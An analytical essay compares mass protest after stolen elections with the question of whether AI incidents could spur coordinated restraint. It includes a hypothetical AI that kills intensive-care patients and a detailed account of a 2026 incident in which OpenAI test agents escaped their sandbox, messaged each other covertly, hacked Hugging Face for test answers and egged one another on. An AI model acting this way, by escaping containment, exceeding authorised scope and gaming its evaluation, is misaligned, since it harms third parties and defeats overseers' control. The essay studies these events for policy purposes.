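Venezuela's opposition had better evidence than Belarus's. The government barred its most popular leader, María Corina Machado, from running in the July 2024 presidential election, and she campaigned for a little-known retired diplomat, Edmundo González. Venezuelan voting machines print a tally when polls close. Opposition witnesses collected these tallies from more than 80% of the machines and published them online. The tallies showed González with about two-thirds of the vote. The electoral council declared President Nicolás Maduro the winner with about 51% and never published results by polling station.

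Protests broke out the next day, including in poor districts that had long supported the government. The security forces arrested about 2,000 people, and some two dozen people died. Military leaders declared their loyalty to Maduro, González went into exile, and Maduro began a new term in January 2025. He lost power a year later, when US forces captured him in a raid.

The tallies removed most of the doubt about who had won, but they did nothing to make the streets safer.

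### Was the stolen election only the final straw?

Some scholars of revolution would say that stories like Serbia's overstate the election's role. The sociologist Michael Kimmel compared a country before a revolution to a highly flammable house. A stray match may start the fire, but another match would have started it too, so explaining the fire means studying the house. Edgar Kiser and Margaret Levi went further and treated the events just before a revolution as triggers rather than causes. Timothy Wickham-Crowley added that many similar incidents set off nothing.

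If any match would do, earlier ones should have worked, and Thompson and Kuntz answer the objection by listing those that failed in the same countries:

| Country | Earlier provocation | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Philippines | The murder of Benigno Aquino in 1983 | About two million people at his funeral and years of protest, but Marcos stayed and moderates lost hope |
| Serbia | The loss of Kosovo in 1999 | Daily marches from September that dwindled and ended by mid-December |
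| Serbia | A police raid on an opposition broadcasting centre in May 2000 | Attendance at protests continued to fall |
| Ukraine | Tapes in 2000 linking President Kuchma to a journalist's murder | A protest movement that faded, returned and failed again |
| Georgia | A raid on an independent television company in 2001 | Several thousand protesters, whom Shevardnadze appeased with concessions |

The lost war is the most telling example, because it hurt far more people than a falsified vote count and came only a year before Milošević fell. Earlier protests had not built steadily towards an uprising either. In 1996 Milošević refused to recognise opposition victories in local elections, but gave in after months of demonstrations. The opposition then returned to its quarrels, and many of the marchers became more apathetic than before.

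The reply has limits. An earlier provocation can fail to bring down a regime but still weaken it. The political scientist Taras Kuzio argued that four years of protest against Kuchma had trained and equipped the people who led Ukraine's uprising in 2004. In Kyrgyzstan in 2005, protesters overthrew the president even though no opposition group could claim that he had stolen a national election from it. Thompson and Kuntz attributed this to the examples of Serbia, Georgia and Ukraine. If so, a lesser trigger can be enough once people have seen others succeed, which partly supports Kimmel's view.

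Thompson and Kuntz also had to explain why stolen elections set off no democratic uprising in Panama in 1989, Burma in 1990, Algeria in 1991–92 and Nigeria in 1993. They argue that people in most of these countries lacked long experience of contested elections, so did not regard them as a right, and that military rulers had frightened them. The Burmese army, for example, had massacred protesters two years before the vote. Belarus in 2020 had a civilian president and regular elections, and its people did protest in enormous numbers, but the president stayed in power. The conditions that Thompson and Kuntz identified may therefore be better at explaining mass protest than a ruler's departure.

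### Why some rulers left and others stayed

*The Ballot and the Street* (2014) contrasts two accounts of these uprisings. Tucker, like Thompson and Kuntz, emphasises the outrage of ordinary citizens, while others credit coalitions of parties and civic groups that got people to vote, watched the count and organised the protests. The article's evidence, 3,553 protests in Mexico's indigenous municipalities between 1975 and 2000, makes the two accounts hard to separate. Protest peaked around elections but continued between them, because opposition parties gave local movements money and protection all year. In return, the movements supplied votes and rallies, so elections were part of the reason this organisation existed.

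The six main cases can be compared directly:

| Election | Opposition | Independent evidence of the result | Security forces | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines 1986 | United behind Aquino | Volunteers' count | Part of the army rebelled | Marcos fled |
| Serbia 2000 | Eighteen parties behind Koštunica | Parallel count | Most police did not shoot | Milošević conceded |
| Georgia 2003 | Several separate blocs | Parallel count | Let protesters enter parliament | Shevardnadze resigned |
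| Ukraine 2004 | Mostly behind Yushchenko | Exit polls | Did not clear the crowds | Opposition won a new vote |
| Belarus 2020 | Three campaigns behind Tsikhanouskaya | Golos | Beat and arrested protesters | Lukashenko stayed |
| Venezuela 2024 | United behind González | Published machine tallies | Arrested protesters | Maduro stayed |

Unity and good evidence were present in failures as well as successes, and Georgia's opposition won without being united. Rulers left where the security forces refused to fire on the crowd or changed sides. In *Competitive Authoritarianism*, Levitsky and Way (2010) reached a compatible conclusion from a broader comparison of such regimes after the Cold War. They found that regimes with close ties to the West democratised, while elsewhere the outcome depended on how well organised and cohesive the ruling party and the state were.

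Elections matter as well as armed force, because they help cause divisions among the rulers. Few of Milošević's people had deserted him before the vote, and many of the rifts in Ukraine's government appeared only during the crisis. We also can't tell from six well-known cases how often a divided regime survives because nobody protests.

The election mostly explains when people protested, because it brought out crowds within weeks after worse abuses had failed to do so for years. Organisation and an independent count turned suspicion of fraud into a demand that a named winner take office. Whether the ruler then gave way depended more on the loyalty of the police and army, and on help from abroad, than on how many people knew he had lost.

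## What would an AI incident need in order to do an election's job?

The law sets when an election takes place and what its result means, so everyone knows that a candidate with 48% in a two-way race has lost. AI incidents have no such legal rules. If an AI agent copies itself to a server without authorization, some people will see the first sign of a catastrophe, and others will see a software fault that engineers can fix within days.

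### Who decides that something was a warning?

Writers disagree on what to call such events, and AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) collects their definitions. Under one definition, a "warning shot" is a global catastrophe that makes people more careful. A "warning sign" only has to increase concern, whether or not anyone is hurt. A "fire alarm" makes it common knowledge that it is time to act and that acting is socially acceptable. A "Sputnik moment" makes a country feel that a rival has overtaken it, so such an incident could speed up AI development.

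The essayist Gwern, in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, objects that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". People call an event a warning shot only if it didn't cause a disaster, so anyone can argue that the lack of harm proves there was no danger. Someone who promises to worry about AI after a warning shot therefore hasn't committed to being convinced by any particular event.

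Gwern's main example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in 2023. Sydney plainly couldn't carry out its threats, so people laughed, set them to music and got used to them, while Microsoft patched the chatbot. An AI's early attempts at deception will probably look just as clumsy. Similarly, investigators of industrial accidents often find earlier faults that by luck hurt nobody, and that staff had taken as evidence that the plant was safe.

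Even large disasters may not settle the argument. In a forecasting study, Philip Tetlock and others asked people sceptical of AI risk how they would react if a series of AI incidents killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage. The sceptics' estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe would rise only from 0.10% to 0.25%.

This disagreement doesn't stop people from acting alone. Someone alarmed by Sydney could change jobs or stop using the chatbot, whatever anyone else thought of it. Joint action is harder because each person also has to predict how others will interpret the event. Even if everyone has watched the same video, and knows that everyone else has, they may not know what the others concluded from it. In the example of the hundred people, a person joins only if they think each of the others is at least 58% likely to join, so someone who is alarmed by an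 incident but expects half the others to find it funny will stay home.

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) illustrates the problem with a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, compared with 10% for students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reacted, even when the smoke made them cough. Yudkowsky argues that people stay because they are afraid of looking foolish, and that a fire alarm gets them out by making it acceptable to leave, even though it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming under a door. He expects no event to serve as such an alarm for advanced AI.

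Grace (2021) doubts that even real fire alarms work this way, since people often ignore them. In a filmed rerun of the experiment, an alarm was also ringing, and the person surrounded by calm actors still stayed put. Grace thinks concern usually grows because evidence accumulates and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early, which makes it easier for others to speak. If so, people could come to oppose an AI without a single event that everyone recognises. But this takes time, and they would still lack a signal for when to act.

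The vote count suggests an answer to Gwern's objection. A result of 48% also needs interpreting, but people agreed on how to interpret it before they saw it.

### Eight conditions for a warning that works

For an incident to make people restrain dangerous AI development, it would ideally meet eight conditions:

| Condition | What it requires | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event has a realistic chance of happening | People wait for something that never comes |
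| Timely | It happens while people can still prevent something worse | Society already depends too heavily on the AI |
| Visceral | People feel the harm or the threat | The harm stays in statistics or secret files |
| Sudden | The effects arrive within a short period | People get used to each small change |
| Unexpected | It goes well beyond what people thought plausible | They shrug because they saw it coming |
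| Attributed to AI | People believe that AI was responsible, whether or not it was | They blame a criminal, a company or bad luck |
| Producing backlash | It turns people against further development | They demand more AI to protect them |
| Response available | Advocates have a workable policy ready | Officials adopt whatever is easiest |

Meeting some of these conditions makes others harder to meet. A cyberattack on a water company is likely because similar attacks have already happened, but for the same reason it would surprise few people. If an incident had an independent 80% chance of meeting each of the eight conditions, it would meet all of them only about 17% of the time. The conditions are not actually independent, so this is not a forecast, but it shows how people can expect many incidents and still doubt that any will be enough.

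### Pandemics, military uses and cyberattacks

An AI-assisted pandemic would be sudden and terrifying, and AI systems can already help more people attempt dangerous work on pathogens. But it might not be a timely warning, because the disease could overwhelm governments while AI developers carried on. It would also be hard to connect to AI. Scientists still dispute the origin of COVID-19, and a virus may carry no sign that its designer consulted a chatbot. The AI company's records might reveal the connection, but the company may have deleted them or prefer to conceal the misuse, and the culprit may have spread the questions over many accounts. Even with proof, people might not turn against AI while relying on it to develop treatments and detect the next outbreak.

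Military uses of AI have mostly arrived too gradually to shock anyone. The US military began developing its Maven targeting system in 2017, and an estimated 80,000 people now use it. In April 2026 Ukraine captured a position using only unmanned machines, yet the press treats robot assaults mostly as news about the defence industry. Footage of armed robots confronting a crowd in a wealthy democracy would be harder to ignore, but people might blame the police or the manufacturer rather than the companies developing the underlying AI. Armies also have reasons to want more military AI. Ukraine's General Staff credits robots with reducing casualties by up to 30%, and a country that had just lost a drone battle to a rival with better software would probably try to catch up.

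AI's role may be easier to establish in a cyberattack on infrastructure. Investigators can sometimes recognise an AI agent by how fast it writes code, and in 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers had used its coding agent for most of an operation. People also notice attacks that disrupt daily life. A ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline company in 2021 caused fuel shortages and panic buying in the south-eastern United States, whereas a more sophisticated attack that cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours in 2015 made little impression abroad. But each attack makes the next less surprising, and the natural response is to buy AI for defence. After the 2025 operation, Anthropic argued that the abilities the attackers had exploited also made its model crucial to defenders. If a hostile state were responsible for an attack, that state would attract most of the anger.

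None of these three events clearly meets all eight conditions, so an adequate warning may never come. But other kinds of events are possible. In all three, people could blame a human user. There would be no human culprit if a company caught an AI copying itself off the company's computers against orders.

*Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts that visible disasters will come from weaker systems, because an AI capable of taking over would not make clumsy mistakes. Companies could then use such a disaster to justify building smarter AI. If a terrorist tricked an AI into helping with a bioweapon, companies could say that the AI had been too stupid to notice the trick and that the world needed a smarter one.

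The history of other technologies suggests that the conditions are not strict requirements. Three Mile Island, the American nuclear accident of 1979, caused no measurable harm, but it strengthened safety regulation that was already tightening. AI Impacts counts mad cow disease among the events behind a rise in European opposition to genetically modified food in the late 1990s, although the disease had little to do with genetic engineering. By contrast, the suspicion that COVID-19 had escaped from a laboratory produced no significant change in the rules for risky virus research, even though the pandemic killed millions. Campaigners tried to use all of these events, so the list leaves out many forgotten incidents.

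### How does an incident compare with an election?

Elections have six features that help people to act together, and AI incidents usually lack most of them.

An AI incident comes without notice, so nobody can book buses or train observers in advance. It also sets no deadline for acting. Serbians could see that Milošević would keep the presidency if they did nothing, but people worried by an AI incident can always wait for a clearer one.

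Voters answer one question, but after an AI incident people may ask several at once, such as whether the AI was faulty, who was supposed to be watching it, whether the company should pay, and whether anyone should build such systems at all.

An incident may produce a count of victims, but unlike a vote count, that number doesn't show how many people would join a strike or boycott. People may not even hear about the same incident. The essay *Warning Shots* raises the concern that algorithms now show different political groups different realities.

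Most AI incidents harm a few people, while everyone else keeps using a product they find helpful. An AI failure that emptied millions of bank accounts overnight would be much closer to a stolen election, which harms a large number of people at once.

Groups that campaign against dangerous AI exist before an incident, but no ballot pushes them to settle their differences and choose a common demand.

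Finally, an incident leaves people with no obvious next action. They could cancel subscriptions, picket a data centre or write to their representatives, and none of these stands out as the one everyone else will choose.

People may also dispute whether AI caused the incident. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) used ten cases, most of them real, to test rules for responding to incidents. One case had no discrete event that could trigger a response. In another, the accused already knew some toxicology, and nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. In a third, a network of more than 280 websites linked to Russian military intelligence planted propaganda where AI developers would collect it as training data. An audit found that ten major chatbots repeated the network's claims 33% of the time. Intelligence analysts, journalists and auditors uncovered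 the operation, which the AI systems' own records did not reveal.

When the cause of an incident is uncertain, people fall back on their own opinions to guess what others will do, as they do in the model by Little and colleagues when the vote count is inexact. Whether people see an ambiguous incident as a warning or an accident will depend on whether they already feared or liked AI.

### Several thousand deaths in intensive care

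Suppose an AI controls intensive-care equipment in hundreds of hospitals and concludes that the deaths of certain patients would minimize both costs and suffering. It kills several thousand of them in various ways.

At first, nobody knows that several thousand people have died. One hospital reports a power failure. Another blames a faulty update, because that is its technician's best guess. The family of a well-known patient suspects murder, and lawyers for the hospitals and suppliers favour whichever explanation protects their clients. Journalists write about the poor state of hospital technology. By the time investigators compare the cases and identify the AI, many people have settled on another explanation or lost interest. Some don't believe the investigators, and others debate whether hospitals should keep such patients alive.

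Three explanations could survive this confusion, and they lead to different demands:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Who gets the blame | What people demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | Hospitals report different technical faults | The equipment supplier | Repairs and more testing |
| Misuse | One of the victims had enemies | A criminal | Arrests and tighter access |
| Misalignment | The AI brought about the same result in many places by different methods | The AI's developer, and perhaps its competitors | Withdrawal of this AI and others like it |

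In the example of the hundred people, suppose that 90 are furious and ready to act. Of these, 35 believe the cause was a malfunction, 25 misuse and 30 misalignment. Each group's demand needs 60 supporters, so all three fail, and making people angrier would not help. But if an investigation convinced half the people in the other two groups that misalignment was the cause, the misalignment group would grow from 30 to 60. The investigators' report might then unite people better than the deaths did, because everyone would learn its conclusion on the same day, though the shock might have worn off by then.

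### What can preparation change?

Political scientists who study disasters use the term "focusing event" for a rare, sudden and harmful event that the public and policy makers learn about at the same time. Birkland (1998) examined natural disasters and industrial accidents in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* and concluded that most such events change which issues dominate a policy field. Interest groups then often compete to expand the issue or to contain it. An AI company would have strong reasons to contain the issue, and would usually hold the best evidence about what happened.

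*Preparing for a warning shot* argues that people should plan for this contest. It gives several reasons to expect warnings before a catastrophe. Companies replace their models often, so a misaligned model that expects replacement may try something desperate before it is ready. Models are also much better at some tasks than at others, so one may overestimate its abilities and fail in public. And if progress slows, there will be more time for things to go wrong on a small scale.

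The post argues that governments find it easier to react to a failure than to act on a forecast. A pause or compulsory inspection that looks extreme today might become an ordinary proposal after an incident. It quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that much stronger action would depend on stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger. Because the response could be good or bad, people who have decided beforehand what to ask for may have a large influence on it. Deciding early also protects them from being swayed by panic or by their own interests at the time.

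Chernobyl supports this argument. Within five months of the 1986 accident, countries agreed on two treaties, one on early warning and one on mutual assistance. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had the experts and lawyers to draft them, and the Soviet Union was already a member. Similarly, a United Nations body was already preparing an agreement when scientists reported the ozone hole in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later. The chemical company DuPont stopped opposing regulation because it had profitable substitutes for the gases responsible.

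An institution alone is not enough. The International Atomic Energy Agency existed during both Chernobyl and Fukushima, and the two accidents received the same maximum severity rating, but Fukushima led only to a non-binding plan. Chernobyl's fallout had crossed Europe and exposed a specific gap, the lack of any treaty requiring a country to warn its neighbours. AI has no equivalent agency, and its largest developers are in competing countries.

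Preparation can also be misused. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that some American officials wanted to overthrow Iraq's government before the attacks of September 2001, then used the attacks to justify doing so, although Iraq was largely unrelated to them. Prepared politicians could similarly use a minor AI disaster to ban far more dangerous systems, but those who wanted a bigger national AI programme could be just as ready to use it. Campaigners who exaggerate weak evidence to create a warning may also lead people to ignore the next one.

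### Would rivals keep racing after a disaster?

Suppose an incident convinces everyone that advanced AI is dangerous. Tan argues in the May 2026 draft of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that this belief alone would not stop two rivals from racing to deploy it. In Tan's model, whoever deploys first wins a prize if the AI is safe, but both sides suffer the same disaster if it is misaligned.

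If the prize is 40, development costs 20 and the AI has an 80% chance of being safe, the side that deploys first expects 0.8 × 40 − 20 = 12, minus 20% of the damage from a disaster. The other side gets no prize and pays nothing for development, but it has the same expected loss from a disaster. The table compares their payoffs for disasters of different sizes, and the last column shows what each would get if neither deployed.

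| Cost of a disaster to each side | Payoff for deploying first | Payoff if the rival deploys first | Gain from being first | Payoff if neither deploys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | −10 | 12 | 0 |
| 100 | −8 | −20 | 12 | 0 |
| 200 | −28 | −40 | 12 | 0 |

The gain from being first is always 12, because the expected loss from a disaster appears in both payoffs and cancels out. If a disaster means a loss of 100, deploying has a negative expected payoff for any prize below 50, but it still beats coming second for any prize above 25. Tan calls the range between them the "suicide region". A warning shot that makes both sides fear a worse disaster widens this range but doesn't make either side more willing to let the other go first.

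The effect can be worse if each side trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. Suppose each thinks its own AI is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's 70%. The gain from being first is then 22 if a disaster does 100 units of harm, and 32 if it does 200. A frightening incident that makes a disaster look worse therefore gives both sides a stronger reason to hurry.

The result assumes that there are two equal rivals, that the winner takes the whole prize, and that a disaster hurts each side equally whoever causes it. The most important assumption for coordination is that each side takes for granted that the other will deploy. If each thought the other might wait, it would also have to consider the last column of the table.

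When the loss from a disaster is 50, deploying is better whatever the rival does, since 2 is more than 0 and −10 is the worst result. When the loss is 100, a side that expects its rival to wait does better by waiting too, so the rivals face a coordination problem, like the hundred people. Assuming each side is equally likely to be first when both try to deploy, waiting is better if the chance that the rival deploys is below about 57%. When the loss is 200, that limit rises to about 82%. Fear of a larger disaster therefore makes restraint easier, provided the rival can also wait. Tan acknowledges that a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon reaches a similar conclusion for rivals who can still choose whether to race. Tan applies the cancellation result to a race already under way.

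An incident could also change the rivals' estimate of how likely their AI is to be safe. In Tan's equation, if that estimate falls from 80% to 50%, the prize needed to justify deploying first rises from 25 to 40, because a rival that deploys an unsafe AI wins nothing.

Changes to the rules could overturn the result even in the middle of a race:

- **Liability.** If the first side to deploy faced an additional penalty of 100 for a disaster, the prize would have to exceed 50 before racing made sense. Tan suggests making developers deposit money that they forfeit if they deploy without a safety certificate.
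- **Sharing the prize.** If the loser received a third of it, the required prize would rise to 75. If they shared it equally, neither would have any reason to be first.
- **Inspection.** A side that can verify that its rival is years away can afford to wait, although a side that learns it is about to lose may deploy in a hurry.

Tan accepts that an incident severe enough to lead to liability or sharing would change the race. Public anger could have a similar effect without a new law if customers, courts and voters punished whichever company deployed next. The threat of punishment would be believable only if they acted together.

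## Did the AI incidents of 2026 lead people to act together?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. Over the next ten weeks, more than a thousand employees of rival AI companies asked for a way to slow the industry down, leaders of those companies publicly agreed that it should slow down, and six companies signed a safety accord at the White House. These people were plainly responding to one another, but it is less clear what any of them had agreed to do.

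### What happened at Hugging Face?

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, and had switched off some of the safeguards it uses for customers. It ran many copies of the models, called agents, on separate tasks and meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found flaws in an internal service for installing software, used it to leave messages for one another, and reached the internet through it. Some then looked for answers to the test by breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data.

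Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI traced it to its own test, and it said so publicly the next day. OpenAI (2026) first presented it as an unprecedented cyber incident, in which the models had gone to extreme lengths to reach "a rather narrow testing goal". Five weeks later, after studying the agents' records, it described their behaviour as misaligned and called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It also admitted that in late May some of its staff had seen an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet.

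OpenAI drew this conclusion about its own models, although it had reasons to play the incident down. It also had records showing that its models had carried out the attack, so people did not spend months arguing about who did it, as they might in the example of the intensive-care deaths.

Stopping this particular AI took no coordination. OpenAI deactivated the unreleased model that had done most of the damage and restricted access to it. It also paused part of the training of its latest models, and its largest planned run of that training was still on hold in late August. But no company could settle alone whether the whole industry should slow down.

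### Was the AI "rogue"?

Sceptics think the incident is stronger evidence about the test than about the models. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach counts about 17,600 recovered actions over four and a half days and argues that they "do not make a rogue AI". He separates what the models did from what the surrounding system let them do.

OpenAI's findings give this reading some support. The company had told the models to attack software. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages were among those 198. Agents rarely gave up on problems that may have been impossible. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and controls that customers' versions have, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. On this view, OpenAI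 ran a badly designed test in an insecure container and should fix both.

The same records contain evidence against the sceptics. One agent recognised that attacking Hugging Face fell outside its task and paused, then carried on when another agent posted "GO". Other agents saw what was happening and refused to join, so the test did not force every agent to behave this way. Many of the agents that did attack continued after they had the answer, because they wrongly believed that the test also checked how they had found it.

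Nobody had authorised the agents' break-in, but calling them "rogue" is misleading if it suggests a rebellion. They were trying to pass a test, and neither of OpenAI's accounts describes them as hostile to people in general. The two sides disagree about whether much stronger models would use similar methods for ordinary goals, and whether safeguards would stop them. People who agree on every fact of the incident can therefore still disagree about who needs to act. OpenAI can solve the problem by itself if better containment is enough, but if all companies are building models that their safeguards cannot keep up with, they have to act together.

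### What did the employees ask for?

Two members of Congress, a Democrat and a Republican, responded within two days. Their AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on government orders, and it names the Hugging Face incident as an example. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the draft is dated 13 July, before anyone outside the two companies knew of the intrusion. The incident therefore gave the sponsors an argument for a bill that already existed. The bill is also a poor match for the incident, because developers would only have to report events that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and this one began in a test.

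On 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world lacks the tools to deliberately control the speed of AI progress, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They were most worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

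The signatories did not yet ask anyone to slow down. An AI policy specialist told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that many of them wanted only the option of a pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped with the wording. 6abc's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* reports that Anthropic welcomed the "broad agreement", Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately respond.

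*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from the first day, has 1,134 signatories, and the total passed 1,200 within a day. Of the 1,134, nearly a quarter (267) stayed anonymous, even though several of their own bosses had signed. They may have had various reasons, but their anonymity suggests that many people in the industry still hid their views, as Kuran would expect.

### Why didn't they simply agree to slow down?

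Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, which is harder to escape than the problem of the hundred people. Suppose two companies each get 3 points if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other does, each company does better by racing, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Even if both publicly promised to slow down, each would still gain by breaking the promise.

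Now suppose inspectors can catch a company that races while its rival waits, and the penalty reduces its payoff by 2. Racing alone then brings 2 instead of 4, so a company does better by waiting if it expects its rival to wait, but still does better by racing if it expects its rival to race. With these numbers, it should wait if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to wait. The companies now face a coordination problem, and a public event could help by making each company think the other is more likely to wait.

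The tools the employees wanted, such as ways to verify a slowdown, could turn the first situation into the second, so their request was more than a way to put off a decision. But the Hugging Face incident could not provide those tools, however many people it alarmed.

### A resignation that 100 million people saw

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. His post had more than 100 million views within days.

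Others had already said much the same as Coxon. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares Coxon with two earlier researchers who resigned over safety. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in its first two days. Leike was more senior than Coxon, and Coxon's argument was not obviously better, so the audience or the timing probably explains why Coxon drew more attention.

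Several of Coxon's colleagues supported him publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team that works on keeping AI systems to their intended aims, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10% and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligence. These insiders broke ranks, as some insiders do after a stolen election, though most kept their jobs.

Politicians also reacted within about two days. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders was already working on a bill to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models.

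Lichtenberg gives two explanations for the post's reach. One is that people already disliked the industry because of its data centres, the huge buildings full of computers on which AI runs. The other is an "availability cascade", described by Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in which people find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, and it can make agreement look wider than it is. The number of views is therefore poor evidence for Coxon's claims, though people did learn from it that a great many others had seen them.

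But those readers had no specific action to take. Forlini (2026), writing when the post had passed 150 million views, complained that Coxon had not answered "the most essential question" of what people should do about it. By contrast, an opposition leader who announces that an election has been stolen usually also tells people where and when to gather.

### Nine hours in September

At 10 am on Saturday 12 September, Amodei published an essay arguing that companies must slow the pace at which they improve AI. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, wrote an hour later that "Dario is right", although he had not joined the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown. Altman agreed at 12:30 pm, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said at 7 pm that "the direction is correct". The times of the replies come from *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

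The replies were similar to the public reading of the letter in the example of the hundred people. Each leader could see what the previous ones had written and knew that the rest of the industry could see it too. It became harder for any of them to argue, as they could have a week earlier, that rivals would never agree to slow down.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to speed up AI development, and the Hugging Face incident had shown how a group of agents could behave. He conceded that nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group could take over much of the internet's equipment. Similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic and elsewhere, so he thought every leading company should act as though the Hugging Face incident had been its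 own. The incident had mainly harmed two companies, but Amodei was asking the others to treat it as an injury to them all, as citizens might treat a stolen election.

His plan had three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that others can check its promises.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government help where the law requires it.
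3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI promised to match it. Neither company could take the other two steps alone. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* notes that competition law might not let companies agree on a slower pace. Amodei also set a limit on the slowdown, because, he wrote, Chinese projects would pull ahead if American companies slowed by more than their lead. Tan's model predicts this behaviour when a company can see how far behind its rival is. According to Berkowitz, nobody in China was having a similar debate.

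Critics doubted the companies' motives. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. If they did not, he wrote, their calls for a slowdown were either an attempt to get favorable regulation or an election stunt. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that the race was dangerous but objected to letting its leader set the speed. Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and preparing to sell shares, so a slowdown might help it keep its lead. Huang and Isaac, in *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown*, reported that Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, supported independent auditors but said that "a handful of entities" must not control the process.

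Sacks ignored the prisoner's dilemma in his dare, but the dare was still a reasonable test of the parts of the plan that a company could carry out alone. Anthropic and OpenAI partly passed it by agreeing to let evaluators in.

### What did the White House accord add?

President Trump at first dismissed the alarm, saying that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the risks (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*). On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*). Two weeks later he gathered the industry's leaders at the White House to sign a safety accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and letting companies police themselves.

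OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed. The one-page text calls for four layers of control:

- Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they stay within their instructions, including whether they break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks it as well.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees the rest.

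These measures respond directly to what went wrong in July, and the third is close to the first step of Amodei's plan. But none of them limits the speed of development, the subject of the September statements. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Nadella and the heads of several other technology companies attended the meeting without signing. Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks treated the companies as having accepted responsibility for safety.

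A weak agreement can make a stronger one less likely if it persuades people that somebody has dealt with the problem, but it can also give them something to build on. The companies promised to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text mentions that these might later become law. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself. Amodei also welcomed American steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, one of the few results of the autumn to reach beyond the United States.

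Trump did not take a consistent position on AI regulation. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", according to *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (Reuters, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to *Trump warns against robust regulations* (Bloomberg, 2026). A company deciding whether to slow down could not tell from his statements whether its rivals would have to slow down too.

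### Did the public change its mind?

In September, the polling centre AP-NORC surveyed 2,140 American adults and found that 64% thought AI was moving too fast. The result is a public signal that worried people are in the majority. But if 64 of the hundred people in the earlier example held this opinion, the effort would reach 60 only if all but four of them joined. Answering a poll requires no sacrifice, and many people who say AI is moving too fast will not give up anything to slow it.

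In the same poll, 39% trusted neither party on AI. In Serbia, people who disliked Milošević could unite behind Koštunica even if they did not much like him either. Americans worried about AI were in the majority, but just before the November midterm elections they had no obvious candidate to unite behind.

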